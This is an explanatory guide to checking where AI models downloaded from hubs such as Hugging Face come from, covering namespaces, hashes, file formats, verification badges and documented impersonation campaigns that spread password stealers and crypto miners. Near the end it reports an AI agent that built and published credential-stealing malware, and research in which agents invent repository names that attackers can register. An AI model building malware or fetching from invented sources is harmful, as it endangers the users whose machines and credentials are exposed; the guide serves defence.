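# Checking where a downloaded AI model comes from: official repositories, mirrors and new accounts

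## How AI models are published and downloaded

A trained AI model is a set of files, and many developers let anyone download theirs. Most of them publish on a hub, a website that hosts AI models for the public. Hugging Face is the largest hub. The largest in China is ModelScope, which Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation started in 2022. Anyone can open an account on Hugging Face and upload a model under almost any name, including that of someone else's model. A search for a well-known model therefore returns the developer's files alongside copies, compressed versions, retrained variants and, occasionally, malware uploaded under the model's name. Checking where a model comes from means finding out which of these a page offers.

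Hugging Face now hosts over 3 million models by its own count, up from the more than 2 million it reported for 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) had 63,182 to work with when they studied how engineers choose models there, in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*. ModelScope hosts far fewer models, over 170,000 according to its own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The same report puts ModelScope's users at over 25 million. Hugging Face had 13 million in 2025, though the two hubs may well count users differently.

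None of these totals separates originals from copies, but Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, gives some idea of the proportions. Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models and that other people have made more than 300,000 derivatives of them, or roughly 650 for each official model. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, puts the number of derivatives on Hugging Face alone at 151,448. Someone who searches for "Qwen" there mostly sees other people's work, most of it presumably honest.

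### What a repository contains

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, which is a folder plus the history of every change to it. The hub records that history with Git, the system programmers use for source code. In the address openai/privacy-filter, "openai" is the namespace, meaning the account that owns the repository, and "privacy-filter" is a name the account's owner chose. Only the namespace gives any information about the publisher, because any uploader can put a developer's name in the second half, as in the third-party copy at ansulev/OpenAI-Privacy-Filter.

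Privacy Filter is a small model that OpenAI released in 2026 for finding names, account numbers and other personal details in text. Its repository, *privacy-filter*, has a fairly typical file list. The largest file on the front page, model.safetensors (2.8 GB), holds the weights, which are the roughly 1.5 billion numbers that training produced. A 3 kB file, config.json, describes the network that uses those weights (eight layers, a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens and 33 possible output labels), and the loading software needs it to build the network. The tokenizer files define how text is split into tokens, the word fragments that the model takes as input. README.md is the model card, the documentation that visitors see when they open the page. The repository also contains a signature file, model.sig, and two folders that hold the model again in other formats, which bring the total size to 17.4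 GB.

Models built for conversation also include a chat template, which turns a list of messages into the single string that the model reads and marks who is speaking. Privacy Filter has no template because it labels text rather than chatting. The template is easy to overlook because it is tiny, but anyone who edits it can add instructions to every conversation without changing the weights.

Some repositories also include scripts, either Python code that defines an unusual network or helper programs for the user.

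The uploader supplies all of this, including the model card. Visitors tend to treat the card as if the hub had checked it, but an uploader can copy one from another model in seconds.

### Hashes and commits

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the most important hash function here, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of the hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody is known to have produced two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so two files with matching hashes are, for practical purposes, the same file. A hash contains no information about who made the file, so it helps only when the user has a trustworthy hash to compare it with.

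A commit is one saved state of a repository. It has a hash of its own, which Git computes from the contents of the files together with the author, the date, the message and the previous commit. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* has a small example, a language model for Esperanto with two files at two commits (each hash here cut to seven characters):

| Commit | README.md | pytorch_model.bin |
|---|---|---|
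| 2439f60 | d7edf6b | 403450e |
| bbc77c8 | 7cb18dc | 403450e |

Somebody edited the model card between the two commits, so its hash changed. The 321 MB weights file has the same hash in both commits, so its contents did not change. The commit hash also changed because it covers the whole folder.

A commit hash covers a repository's history as well as its files, so an exact copy of a model in another account will normally have the same file hashes but a different commit hash. A user who compares only the commit hashes will wrongly conclude that the files differ.

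Weights are too large for Git to handle well, so the hub keeps them in separate storage, as Hugging Face's *Xet* describes, and leaves a pointer file in the repository. In the older Git LFS format, according to *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026), the pointer records the format's version and the SHA-256 hash and size of the real file. This lets anyone read the hash of a multi-gigabyte file without downloading it.

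### From one line of code to files on disk

Many users never look at the file list. They copy a line such as this one from OpenAI's page into a Python program:

`pipe = pipeline("token-classification", model="openai/privacy-filter")`

The software identifies the model only by the account and model name in quotation marks. It gets the hash of the latest commit on the repository's main branch from the hub and saves it in a small text file on the user's machine. It then downloads the files it needs into a folder called blobs, where each file is named by its hash. In a second folder, snapshots, it creates a subfolder for the commit, containing links to the blobs under their ordinary names, such as config.json. The loader reads the configuration through those links, builds the network and loads the weights into it.

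The downloaded model is stored in a folder named models--openai--privacy-filter, with two hyphens in place of each slash, so a user who has forgotten where a model came from can find the account name there. Files in the blobs folder are named with hashes, but the software takes those names from the hub instead of computing them from the downloaded files, so the names alone don't confirm that the contents match.

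Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* states that a download fetches the latest revision unless the caller specifies another. If the repository has changed since the last download, a request for the latest file fetches the new one, according to Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system*. The same line of code can therefore download different files at different times unless its author pins it to an exact commit.

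None of these steps checks whether the account belongs to the company the user has in mind. Whoever writes the code has to check that, and there is some evidence that people don't. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub, the main site for sharing source code, for the names of 16,977 models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of the models in at least one project. They then looked for recurring patterns of use in 1,156 Python files. The code often passed the model's name straight to a loading function, and none of the patterns included a check on where the model came from.

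That finding has a limited scope. The sample covers only people who used flagged models, and they are probably not the most careful developers. A method that looks for frequent patterns will miss careful practices that are rare. The flagged model with the most references was also a harmless-sounding test file from Hugging Face itself. Still, if checking were routine, the study should have found some trace of it.

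### Files that can run code, and files that should not

The oldest danger is in the weights themselves. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, by default saves weights with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects, usually in files ending in .bin, .pt or .pkl. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out in order, and some of those instructions can import a Python function and call it. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this by adding an instruction to print a taunt to a pickle that holds one harmless sentence. When the file is loaded, the taunt appears and the sentence still loads intact. A real attacker would run code without printing a message, so the file would seem to load normally. Loaders can restrict which functions a pickle may call, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the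 format's use in the major frameworks as pervasive.

Custom model code is easier to see. When the standard library doesn't include a network's design, the repository can supply Python files that define it, and the user allows them to run by adding `trust_remote_code=True` to the loading line. Nguyen and colleagues found that setting beside the names of flagged models. A safe weights format doesn't protect against this code, because the code is in a separate file. Configuration files also deserve some suspicion. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Ding and others on configurations that trigger code during loading without changing the weights.

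A repository can also tell users to run a malicious script. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a case that the security company HiddenLayer found in May 2026. The repository's model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's real documentation, but told readers to run start.bat or loader.py. The loader.py script printed fake training output, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and, on Windows, ran it. The last step in the chain was a program that steals passwords. No choice of file format can prevent this, because the user starts the program by hand.

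Safetensors is the main solution to the pickle problem. A safetensors file contains a header that lists each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, with no instructions for the loader to carry out. Hugging Face's *Model safety* describes the contents as "pure data". *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, published by EleutherAI, a research group that backed the format, explains that it was needed because anyone can upload to the hub, and the best Hugging Face could do with existing PyTorch files was flag the suspicious ones. GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp and other programs that run models on personal computers, also holds data, and combines the weights, settings, tokenizer and often the chat template in one file.

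Both formats are meant to hold only data, but an attacker could still use a malformed file to exploit a bug in the software that reads them, which is why the audit was worth doing. A file that runs no code can also still contain a bad model. Jiang and colleagues point to research on models that score well on standard tests but fail on inputs that an attacker chose in advance.

### Who published it, are the bytes the same, and is it safe?

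People who ask whether a download is "the real one" are usually asking about its provenance, integrity and safety all at once. Provenance covers who published the files and what happened to them between the developer and the user, though Jiang and colleagues use the word more broadly for a model's whole lineage, including its training data. Integrity means that the files are identical, byte for byte, to those the developer published. Safety concerns whether running the files will do harm.

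The account that publishes a model may not belong to the organization that made it. One user duplicated OpenAI's repository under another account. OpenAI did not publish this copy, although the copied model card still reads "Shared by: OpenAI" and the commit lists a co-author with the handle charles-oai. The weights may well be OpenAI's, since the pointer file lists their size as 2,798,989,498 bytes, which fits the 2.8 GB on OpenAI's own page. But a matching size is weak evidence, because tampered weights take up as much space as genuine ones. Matching SHA-256 hashes would confirm that the weights are the same. If every file matched, the copy would be as safe to run as the original at that time, but the account's owner could later change it.

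Confirming where a model came from does not show that it is safe. An intruder in a developer's systems could publish malware from the developer's real account. Hugging Face gives a similar caution about signed commits, which show where a file came from but do not guarantee that it is harmless.

### Four kinds of repository

An official repository belongs to an account that the developer controls and identifies as its own. Linking an account to a company requires evidence from outside the hub, such as OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter on its own website. An official repository can still include code from people outside the company. The latest commit in OpenAI's repository, for example, adds sample code from a Hugging Face employee.

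A mirror is a copy of a repository or a whole hub that is meant to be identical to the original. The duplicate of Privacy Filter is presented as a mirror. A copy with a single changed weight is not a mirror, even if it is described as one on its model card.

A converted copy is one in which a third party has compressed the weights or changed their format, often so that the model fits on a laptop. Its hashes cannot match the developer's, so a legitimate converted copy fails an integrity check just as a tampered one does. Copies that developers convert themselves, such as the extra formats in OpenAI's repository, are still official.

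An imitation is a repository meant to be mistaken for a known developer's release. Its purpose defines it more than its contents do, since it could include an exact copy of the developer's weights alongside a script that steals passwords.

Many derivatives on a hub belong to none of these groups. A fine-tuned model, which somebody has trained further on new data, is a new model with its own publisher. Its user has to check both the account behind the extra training and the repository the starting weights came from.

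## Finding the developer's official account

A repository's own page is a poor place to find out who uploaded it, because the uploader writes the model card and picks the model's name. A better place to start is one that only the developer can edit, such as its website, its own paper or the page where it keeps its source code. If OpenAI's website links to a repository, someone with access to the website added that link. An imitator can't do that, even after copying OpenAI's model card word for word.

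A link from a model's page to its developer is very weak evidence. OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter also appears on the website of FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers. The copy includes the line "Developed by: OpenAI" and the address of OpenAI's source code. FriendliAI has an ordinary business reason to show the card, but an impostor could show the same text. Profile details are weak evidence too. The Hugging Face user qwen-llm has the display name "Qwen2.5" and lists the handle QwenLM, which Qwen's developers use on GitHub. The account has 18 followers, no models and no organization, and nothing on it shows who owns it. On its real account, OpenAI welcomes visitors to its "official Hugging Face organization", but anybody could paste that phrase into a fake one.

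### From OpenAI's release page to openai/privacy-filter

OpenAI released Privacy Filter on April 22, 2026. Someone who has heard of the model and wants the real files can find them like this:

1. Type openai.com into the browser instead of following an advertisement or a link in a message. Everything after this depends on being on OpenAI's real website.
2. Open the release page, "Introducing OpenAI Privacy Filter", and scroll to the Availability section near the end. OpenAI offers the model there on Hugging Face and GitHub, and both names are links.
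3. Follow the Hugging Face link and look at the address bar. The site should be huggingface.co, and after it should come openai, a slash and privacy-filter.
4. Read the namespace one character at a time: o, p, e, n, a, i. It has six lowercase letters, with no digit or hyphen, and the slash comes straight after the i.
5. Copy the model's name from this page into the program. OpenAI's repository page has loading code ready to copy, so there is no need to retype the name or take it from a tutorial.

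The fourth step matters because people read familiar words whole and don't look at the letters. Many readers would still see "openai" in a name with a hyphen after "open", or with a lowercase L at the end instead of an i. *Open Models for Students & Research*, a Hugging Face page about OpenAI's gpt-oss models, names the company in two consecutive sentences, and the second time the name ends in a lowercase L. This is almost certainly a typing error, and in many fonts it is invisible. A text editor compares the actual characters, so anyone in doubt can copy the namespace from the developer's link, paste it into the editor's search box and see whether it matches the one in their code.

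The part of the name after the slash needs less attention, because a match there doesn't prove that the model is official. The imitation that HiddenLayer found, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, copied that part exactly.

Hugging Face serves small apps and web pages from a second domain, hf.space, where a hyphen rather than a slash separates the account name from the page name. The students' page is at openai-gpt-oss-grants-readme. A reader can't tell from this address alone whether the account is openai or a longer name that anybody might have registered. The account's page on huggingface.co shows the full name, which is openai-gpt-oss-grants.

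A link from OpenAI's website to one model's repository also confirms which account is OpenAI's. Only members of an organization can create repositories in its namespace, so the link confirms the origin of the dozens of other models there too. However, an intruder who could edit the release page could point the link at another repository. It helps to check that OpenAI's GitHub page leads to the same account, since the intruder would then have needed to break into both. A link can also become outdated, because accounts sometimes change owners.

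Some developers give less precise directions. On its GitHub code page, Qwen directs readers to its Hugging Face and ModelScope organizations and tells them to search there for names that start with "Qwen3-". That is nearly as good as a direct link if the reader searches inside the organization and not the whole hub. For the format that Apple's MLX software reads, Qwen only suggests looking on Hugging Face for models ending in "MLX", without naming an account. Any uploader can end a model's name that way, so this advice helps a user find the right format but not the right publisher.

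### What the "Verified" badge shows

Hugging Face puts a "Verified" badge at the top of some organizations' pages. Staff replies in abdusahmbzuai's forum thread *Organization Verification* explain it most clearly. One participant complained that other people had registered their organization's name and were using its logos, and asked how the account had passed verification. The account had not been verified. The staff member, who took the complaint to be about the account jina-ai, replied that anyone can create an organization under any name. Hugging Face grants the badge separately, to attest "that the org is who they claim they are".

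The staff member suggested that the complainant open a new organization, for instance as jinaai, and ask for a badge. Hugging Face could also ask the holder of the old name to hand it over, or the company could write to the legal department. These steps take time, and in the meantime the most obvious spelling of a company's name may belong to a stranger, so following a link is more reliable than guessing the namespace.

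To get the badge, an administrator enters the organization's domain name in the account settings. According to a later reply in that thread, Hugging Face verifies the organization if its members have email addresses at that domain. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* also connects the badge with a verified domain name. The thread's first reply describes the process as manual, and in KhalidF's thread *Organization email domain pending verification*, a staff member writes that the company reviews these requests regularly and grants the badge "if everything looks good". Neither thread explains what else the reviewers check.

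The badge means, roughly, that someone at Hugging Face accepted the connection between an account and a domain, mainly because the account's members have email addresses there. This is fairly good evidence, since an impostor would find it much harder to get a working mailbox at openai.com than to copy OpenAI's logo.

However, the badge only confirms a link to a domain, and anyone can buy a domain and set up mailboxes there. The Hugging Face organization openaihpc has one member, no models and its own website, openaihpc.cn. It has no badge and may have nothing to do with OpenAI. If it applied for a badge and the reviewer approved, the badge would correctly confirm the link to openaihpc.cn, but a hurried visitor would see "openai" next to "Verified". A reviewer might well refuse a domain that resembled a famous company's, but users can't count on that, so they should also read the website address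 in the header.

It also matters who inside the organization uploaded a model. Hugging Face's *Managing organizations* explains that once an organization sets a domain name, any user with a matching email address can join. At a university this could include every student. Boudier, in *Hugging Face Enterprise* (2026), describes free organizations as places where "everyone has access to everything", although administrators can change a member's role, and paying organizations can require approval for new members. A badge on a university's account is therefore good evidence that the account belongs to the university, but much weaker evidence that the university endorses a particular model.

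### Other labels that resemble the badge

Account headers on Hugging Face also show a type, such as "company" or "community", and sometimes the name of a paid plan. The label "Enterprise" only shows what the organization has bought, though it is easy to mistake for a mark of approval. Boudier, who works at Hugging Face, writes that startups can buy a Team plan themselves with a credit card, and that anyone can try the Enterprise features for as little as $20.

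The plan and the badge are independent. OpenAI's account had both in December 2025. Deeploy, a small company, has a badge but no plan label. The account v2799316719 has an Enterprise label but no badge and no public models. The Hugging Face account that appears to be ModelScope's own has neither a label nor a badge.

| Account | Type | Plan label | "Verified" badge | Website in header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
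| OpenAI | company | Enterprise | yes | openai.com |
| Deeploy | company | none | yes | deeploy.ml |
| v2799316719 | company | Enterprise | no | none |
| ModelScope | community | none | no | modelscope.cn |
| openaihpc | non-profit | none | no | openaihpc.cn |

The hub also shows the word "verified", in lowercase, beside some commits. This refers only to the signature on that commit, and an account with no badge can have signed commits. The word appears beside the latest commit, 1e0d4f3, in openai-community's *openai-gpt*, a repository for OpenAI's first GPT model. It doesn't appear beside the latest commit, 7ffa9a0, in OpenAI's official Privacy Filter repository.

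### Why a missing badge proves little

Qwen is the best example because so many people depend on it. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that it is the most downloaded family of open models even by Hugging Face's count, which is lower than Alibaba's. Yet at one point its official account had no verification badge. In *Request Organization Verification for “Qwen” (Official Alibaba Tongyi Lab LLM Series)*, issue 1931 in the tracker for Hugging Face's documentation, the user myazid asked for one and argued that it would prevent impersonation and help people identify the authentic releases.

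The request probably didn't come from Alibaba. It looks like an unfinished template, with "insert number if known" where the download figures should be and the contact email not filled in. It has no visible reply. It may also have gone to the wrong place, since the usual procedure starts in the organization's own settings, which outsiders can't open. Qwen may have received its badge since then, which the header of its account would show.

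The badge was never necessary for identifying the account, because Qwen's code page already linked to the account. Qwen's website, qwenlm.github.io, links to it too, but the website and the code page are both controlled through the same GitHub account, QwenLM. GitHub gives addresses of that form to the owner of the matching account, so anyone who took over QwenLM could change both links. A link from one of Alibaba's own domains would be independent confirmation.

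Official accounts can lack a badge for mundane reasons. In *Organization domain name denied even though I am from that organization*, an employee of a large research company describes two Hugging Face organizations run by colleagues. Hugging Face accepted one for a badge and denied the other. The employee got no notice and found the refusal by chance in the settings, which had no button to reapply. The workaround was to delete the domain name, save the page and re-enter the name, which put the request back in the queue.

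Nobody seems to have published the share of official accounts that have a badge, so it is unclear whether a missing one is a useful warning. Boudier puts the number of organizations on the hub at over 400,000, and staff probably haven't reviewed most of them by hand. ModelScope and openaihpc have the same blanks in the table above, although ModelScope runs the largest hub in China and openaihpc has no models. When a badge is missing, it makes sense to look for the developer's own link.

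### How GitHub and other platforms check publishers

Many developers keep their code on GitHub and link from there to their models. GitHub also has a "Verified" badge for organizations, and it explains the verification procedure more fully than Hugging Face does. According to GitHub's *Verifying or approving a domain for your organization*, an owner of the organization names a domain, and GitHub supplies a short text to add to the domain's DNS records, the public settings that direct traffic to a website. Only someone who manages the domain can add this text. The change may take up to 72 hours to spread, and the owner then asks GitHub to check for the text.

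GitHub displays the badge only if the website and email address on the organization's profile match the verified domain. If the profile shows www.example.com as the website and an email address at example.com, the owner has to verify both domains. This prevents an organization from getting the badge by verifying one domain and displaying another.

Requiring control of a company's DNS is stricter than requiring a company email address, since thousands of employees may have an address but only a few can edit the DNS. Hugging Face's manual review, however, lets a person notice when a domain imitates a famous one, and GitHub's instructions include no step for this. The owner can also delete the DNS text once GitHub's badge appears, so the badge shows only that the organization controlled the domain on the day of the check.

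ModelScope, Kaggle (Google's data science site, which also hosts models), Ollama and NVIDIA's model catalog don't appear to publish comparable explanations of how they verify a publisher. On those platforms, the main evidence that an account is official is a link to it from the developer. Qwen's website, for example, links to its ModelScope and Kaggle accounts.

The source of a model is harder to check in Ollama, a program that downloads models and runs them on the user's computer, because its short commands, such as `ollama run qwen3:8b`, contain no account name. Qwen warns that Ollama's names may not match its own. In August 2025, for example, `qwen3:30b-a3b` on Ollama led to a compressed copy of a later "Thinking" version, while Qwen used the name Qwen3-30B-A3B for the original model from April. Qwen advises users to check Ollama's list of tags, which shows what each short name currently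 stands for.

### Several accounts, or no website

A link to one account doesn't confirm another with a similar name. Several Hugging Face accounts with different owners have "openai" in their names. Hugging Face staff maintain openai-community, which holds GPT-2 and other models that predate the hub. Anyone who downloads GPT-2 there is relying on Hugging Face to have copied it faithfully. The students' page on openai-gpt-oss-grants thanks visitors for their interest in OpenAI's model, as OpenAI might. Before treating that account as official, a user should find a link to it from openai.com or from the confirmed openai account.

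Some communities say they are unofficial. DeepSeek Community does, and it names deepseek-ai as the Chinese company's official organization. Saying this is more believable than claiming to be official, since an impostor would have little reason to call itself unofficial. But the statement about deepseek-ai still comes from a third party, so the place to confirm it is DeepSeek's own website.

The same method works for individuals. Giles Thomas, who trains small language models as a hobby and writes about it, lists his Hugging Face repositories on his blog. Thomas (2026) explains in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 31* that he trained the model gpjt/8xa100m40 on a machine with eight 40 GB A100 chips. Few people would recognize that repository by its name, but the blog connects it to him and to his description of how he made it. This doesn't require Hugging Face's badge, which is for organizations.

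Developers with no website can use a paper or a code page in the same way, as long as nobody else can edit it. Some have only their account on the hub, so there is no outside identity to confirm, and a user can establish only that the new model comes from the same account as earlier ones. That may be enough for someone who already knows and trusts the earlier work. Anyone else has to decide whether to run the model based on what is in the files.

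## Repositories that imitate a known developer

People who follow a developer's own link rarely end up at an imitation, but many people find models through the hub's search box or its list of trending models. Some imitations there rely on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a name close to a well-known one and waits for people to mistype or misread it. On a model hub, the attacker may not need a spelling mistake, because the part of the repository name after the slash can be an exact copy.

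### The fake Privacy Filter

On May 7, 2026, fifteen days after OpenAI released Privacy Filter, HiddenLayer found malicious code in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which by then was one of the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. The repository copied OpenAI's model card with one important change. OpenAI's card gives a line of Python for loading the model, but the copy told readers to download the whole repository and run start.bat or loader.py. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scripts were supposed to install the model's dependencies and start it. Many legitimate research projects have similar instructions, so many readers would not have found the request odd.

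The function in loader.py that fetched and ran the attacker's command was named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, but it did not verify anything. The command came from a public text-sharing page, which the attacker could edit at any time to change the malware without touching the repository. Comparing the repository's hashes from day to day, or pinning a commit, would not have revealed the change.

On Linux and macOS the command failed, and the script hid the error. On Windows the command led to two more downloads and then to a program that collected saved passwords and cookies from Firefox, Chrome and related browsers. It also took Discord logins, cryptocurrency wallets, saved server logins and screenshots. A website may accept stolen cookies in place of both a password and a second login step.

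HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran a file from the repository on Windows to wipe the machine instead of trying to clean it, and not to log in to anything from it before wiping it. They should then change every password stored on it and move any cryptocurrency to a new wallet created on a clean device. Hugging Face confirmed that the repository broke its terms of service and removed it.

### Who liked it

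Before its removal, the repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 504 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names consisting of a first name, a hyphen, a last name and digits. Another 153 had names that joined an adjective to a noun and added digits. Only 10 followed neither pattern.

One such name is weak evidence of a fake account, since many real people add digits to their names. But real users would also choose nicknames, initials and company names, so it is hard to see how 98.5% of them could have names that fit just two templates. HiddenLayer concludes that the download and like counts were "almost certainly artificially inflated".

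The evidence is stronger for the likes than for the downloads. An average of nearly four downloads a second is suspicious for an obscure account, but a repository at the top of the trending list also attracts real visitors, and automated systems can download a file many times. Nobody knows how many people ran the scripts, and the number can't be worked out from the download count.

### Six more repositories under anthfu

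Some of the accounts that liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed a user called anthfu. HiddenLayer found six repositories under that account, all uploaded on April 24, two days after OpenAI's release. Each contained a nearly identical loader.py that fetched its command from the same text-sharing page. Five had "GGUF" in their names, as converted copies for personal computers often do, including Bonsai-8B-gguf and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-APEX-GGUF. The sixth was called DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

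These repositories are harder to judge than the fake Privacy Filter. OpenAI's website shows where the real Privacy Filter is, but there may be no such page for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-Claude-4.6-Opus-Reasoning-Distilled-GGUF, another of the six. Its name suggests that an independent developer trained a Qwen model on the output of Anthropic's Claude and that somebody then converted the result to the GGUF format. Hobbyists do make such models, and a user would not expect Alibaba or Anthropic to link to one, so a missing link is not a warning sign.

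Instructions to run a Python loader for a GGUF file are a clue that a repository may be an imitation. Programs such as llama.cpp open GGUF files directly, so the instructions are suspicious unless there is a good reason for the loader.

The same attackers may also have been active outside model hubs. HiddenLayer saw a domain from the attack distributing a second program, which contacted a server known from a malicious package on npm, the main hub for JavaScript software. HiddenLayer describes the connection as possible but unproven.

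### What a careful user could have noticed

The copied card and the trending position both made the page look safe. The signs that something was wrong were elsewhere:

| | OpenAI's release | The imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Account | openai | Open-OSS |
| Linked from OpenAI's release page | yes | no |
| How to start the model | a line of Python that uses a standard library | download everything and run start.bat or loader.py |
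| Windows asks for administrator rights | no | yes, after the script starts |

Someone who knows that OpenAI's account is called openai can tell from the name Open-OSS that the repository isn't OpenAI's. Checking the spelling doesn't help anyone else, because Open-OSS isn't a misspelling of openai. The name may even have seemed familiar, since OpenAI calls its best-known downloadable models gpt-oss. Loading a model doesn't require administrator rights, and although the attacker's code was already running when the request for them appeared, refusing it and disconnecting the machine would still have been sensible.

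Some imitations contain no model, and their small size shows it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, March 2026) describes a repository called LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model that claimed to hold a Qwen2 model. Its only "weights" were a 10.2 kB pickle file that gave the attacker remote control of the user's machine. At about two bytes per number, the rate for Privacy Filter, a file that size would hold some 5,000 numbers, while the smallest Qwen2 model has about half a billion. The problem was visible in the file list, yet the repository had 108 downloads in three days.

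Attackers can also imitate very small models, so that a small file looks normal. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered that autumn, in which 31 repositories on seven Hugging Face accounts posed as tiny Qwen2 models, the kind engineers use to test a server. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by October 28 but contained no model. Its Python code installed a program that used the victim's graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. The code could run only if the user had allowed it with `trust_remote_code`, but then it ran before any weights would have loaded.

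As with the fake Privacy Filter, the download count doesn't show how many machines the attacker infected. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which suggests a modest operation.

An attacker can also use the name of a model that doesn't exist yet. *Malicious DeepSeek‑R2 PyTorch Model Discovered Hosting XMRig Miner* (Peles) reports a cryptocurrency miner in dtonala/DeepSeek-R2, a repository named after the expected successor to DeepSeek's popular R1. There was no official DeepSeek-R2 to compare it with. The file format was still a clue, because DeepSeek published its models as safetensors and this one was a PyTorch file. A better check was whether DeepSeek had announced the model.

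### Why removing imitations doesn't end a campaign

Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave of fake Qwen2 models. According to Antipov, 19 new repositories appeared within days. When Hugging Face later blocked the most popular one, a copy remained available from another account. Attackers can easily open new accounts, so a removed fake can return under a different name within days.

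AI agents can now do much of the work of creating fake repositories, so an attacker doesn't need to write each one by hand. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned on November 24, 2026. The repository had no weights, only a program that steals credentials. The security company JFrog traced it to an AI agent. The attempt was clumsy. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the malware ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's keys to Hugging Face, where JFrog found them. The account returned five hours later under a new name with another empty model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

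Removing a model from one hub also doesn't remove copies on others. In November 2026 a researcher found malicious GGUF files in five Hugging Face repositories, at least three of which had "Qwen" in their names. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by November 29 Hugging Face had disabled all five, but one of the files was still on Ollama as timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it without downloading the model, by comparing the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's file list with that of the known malicious file.

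### How common imitation is

*I see models being a whole other thing* (2023), a study of how people name models, lists attacks that used misspelled npm package names but says its authors could not point to an equivalent on Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warned about people who registered well-known organizations' names on Hugging Face. 5stars217, who had used malicious models in authorized security tests, wrote in *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (2024) that such attacks were practical mainly because of how Hugging Face handled organizations and the confusion this allowed about who owned a name.

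The most widely quoted figure is 1,574 suspected imitations. It comes from academic researchers who in 2025 compared more than a million Hugging Face models with the 100 most downloaded ones. They also examined datasets, which they compared with the 100 at the top of the trending list, and organizations:

| | Examined | Flagged | Signs of bad intent among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
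| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of intentional impersonation, based on a sample |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

The researchers labelled 1,574 models, roughly one in 650, "potentially malicious". Only about a tenth of these, some 160 models, had characteristics that pointed to harm. The researchers labelled the rest mainly because of their names.

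A similar name doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive. *I see models being a whole other thing* points out that a small change to a well-known name is a warning sign for ordinary software packages but a less reliable one for AI models, whose names usually describe what is inside. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B differ by one character, and Qwen made both. People who retrain or compress a model normally keep its name so that others can see what they started from, so most of the hundreds of thousands of Qwen derivatives have names similar to the originals.

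Even for ordinary software, where names are a better guide than they are for AI models, automatic detectors flag many legitimate packages. *TypoSmart* (2025) presents a detector for six package hubs that produced 70.4% fewer false alarms than earlier work and helped remove 3,658 typosquatting packages in one month.

Name comparisons also miss some imitations. The fake Qwen2 model that halaali198 found was called lqc_model, which does not resemble the name of any known model, and the false claim appeared somewhere other than the name. A comparison with the 100 most downloaded models can miss fakes of a model released in the past week, when people are most likely to be searching for it.

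Scanning the files themselves gives a much smaller number. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found the five that KIberblick later checked. The "victims" in the title are the five repositories' 2,428 downloads, though some people who downloaded a file may never have opened it. The small share of infected repositories is reassuring, but the investigation concerned malware hidden in GGUF files, and most of the fakes described above relied on scripts or pickle files. A scan also misses anything the hub has already deleted.

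These figures measure different things, and none gives the chance that a particular download is an imitation. That chance depends heavily on how the user found the model. Following OpenAI's link carries almost no risk of getting the fake, but a user who opened the top trending model on May 7 may well have gotten it.

### When an AI agent picks the repository

Programmers increasingly ask an AI agent to fetch a project and often give only its name, so the agent has to supply the account name itself. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that agents often invent an account name, and that different models tend to invent the same one. If nobody owns that name, an attacker can register it and wait for agents to fetch from it. The researchers call this HalluSquatting, after "hallucination", the term for a model's confident inventions.

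The researchers experimented with GitHub projects and add-ons for AI assistants, not models on Hugging Face. But they name Hugging Face as another hub from which agents fetch files, and its addresses have the same two-part form as GitHub's.

The main experiment used ten GitHub projects from 2025 that were popular at the time and five famous ones from 2013 to 2018. The researchers asked six language models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for the command that downloads each project, 100 times per model and project, with no web access. The models gave the wrong address in 0.9% of answers for the old projects and 92.4% for the recent ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, none of the 100 answers was right.

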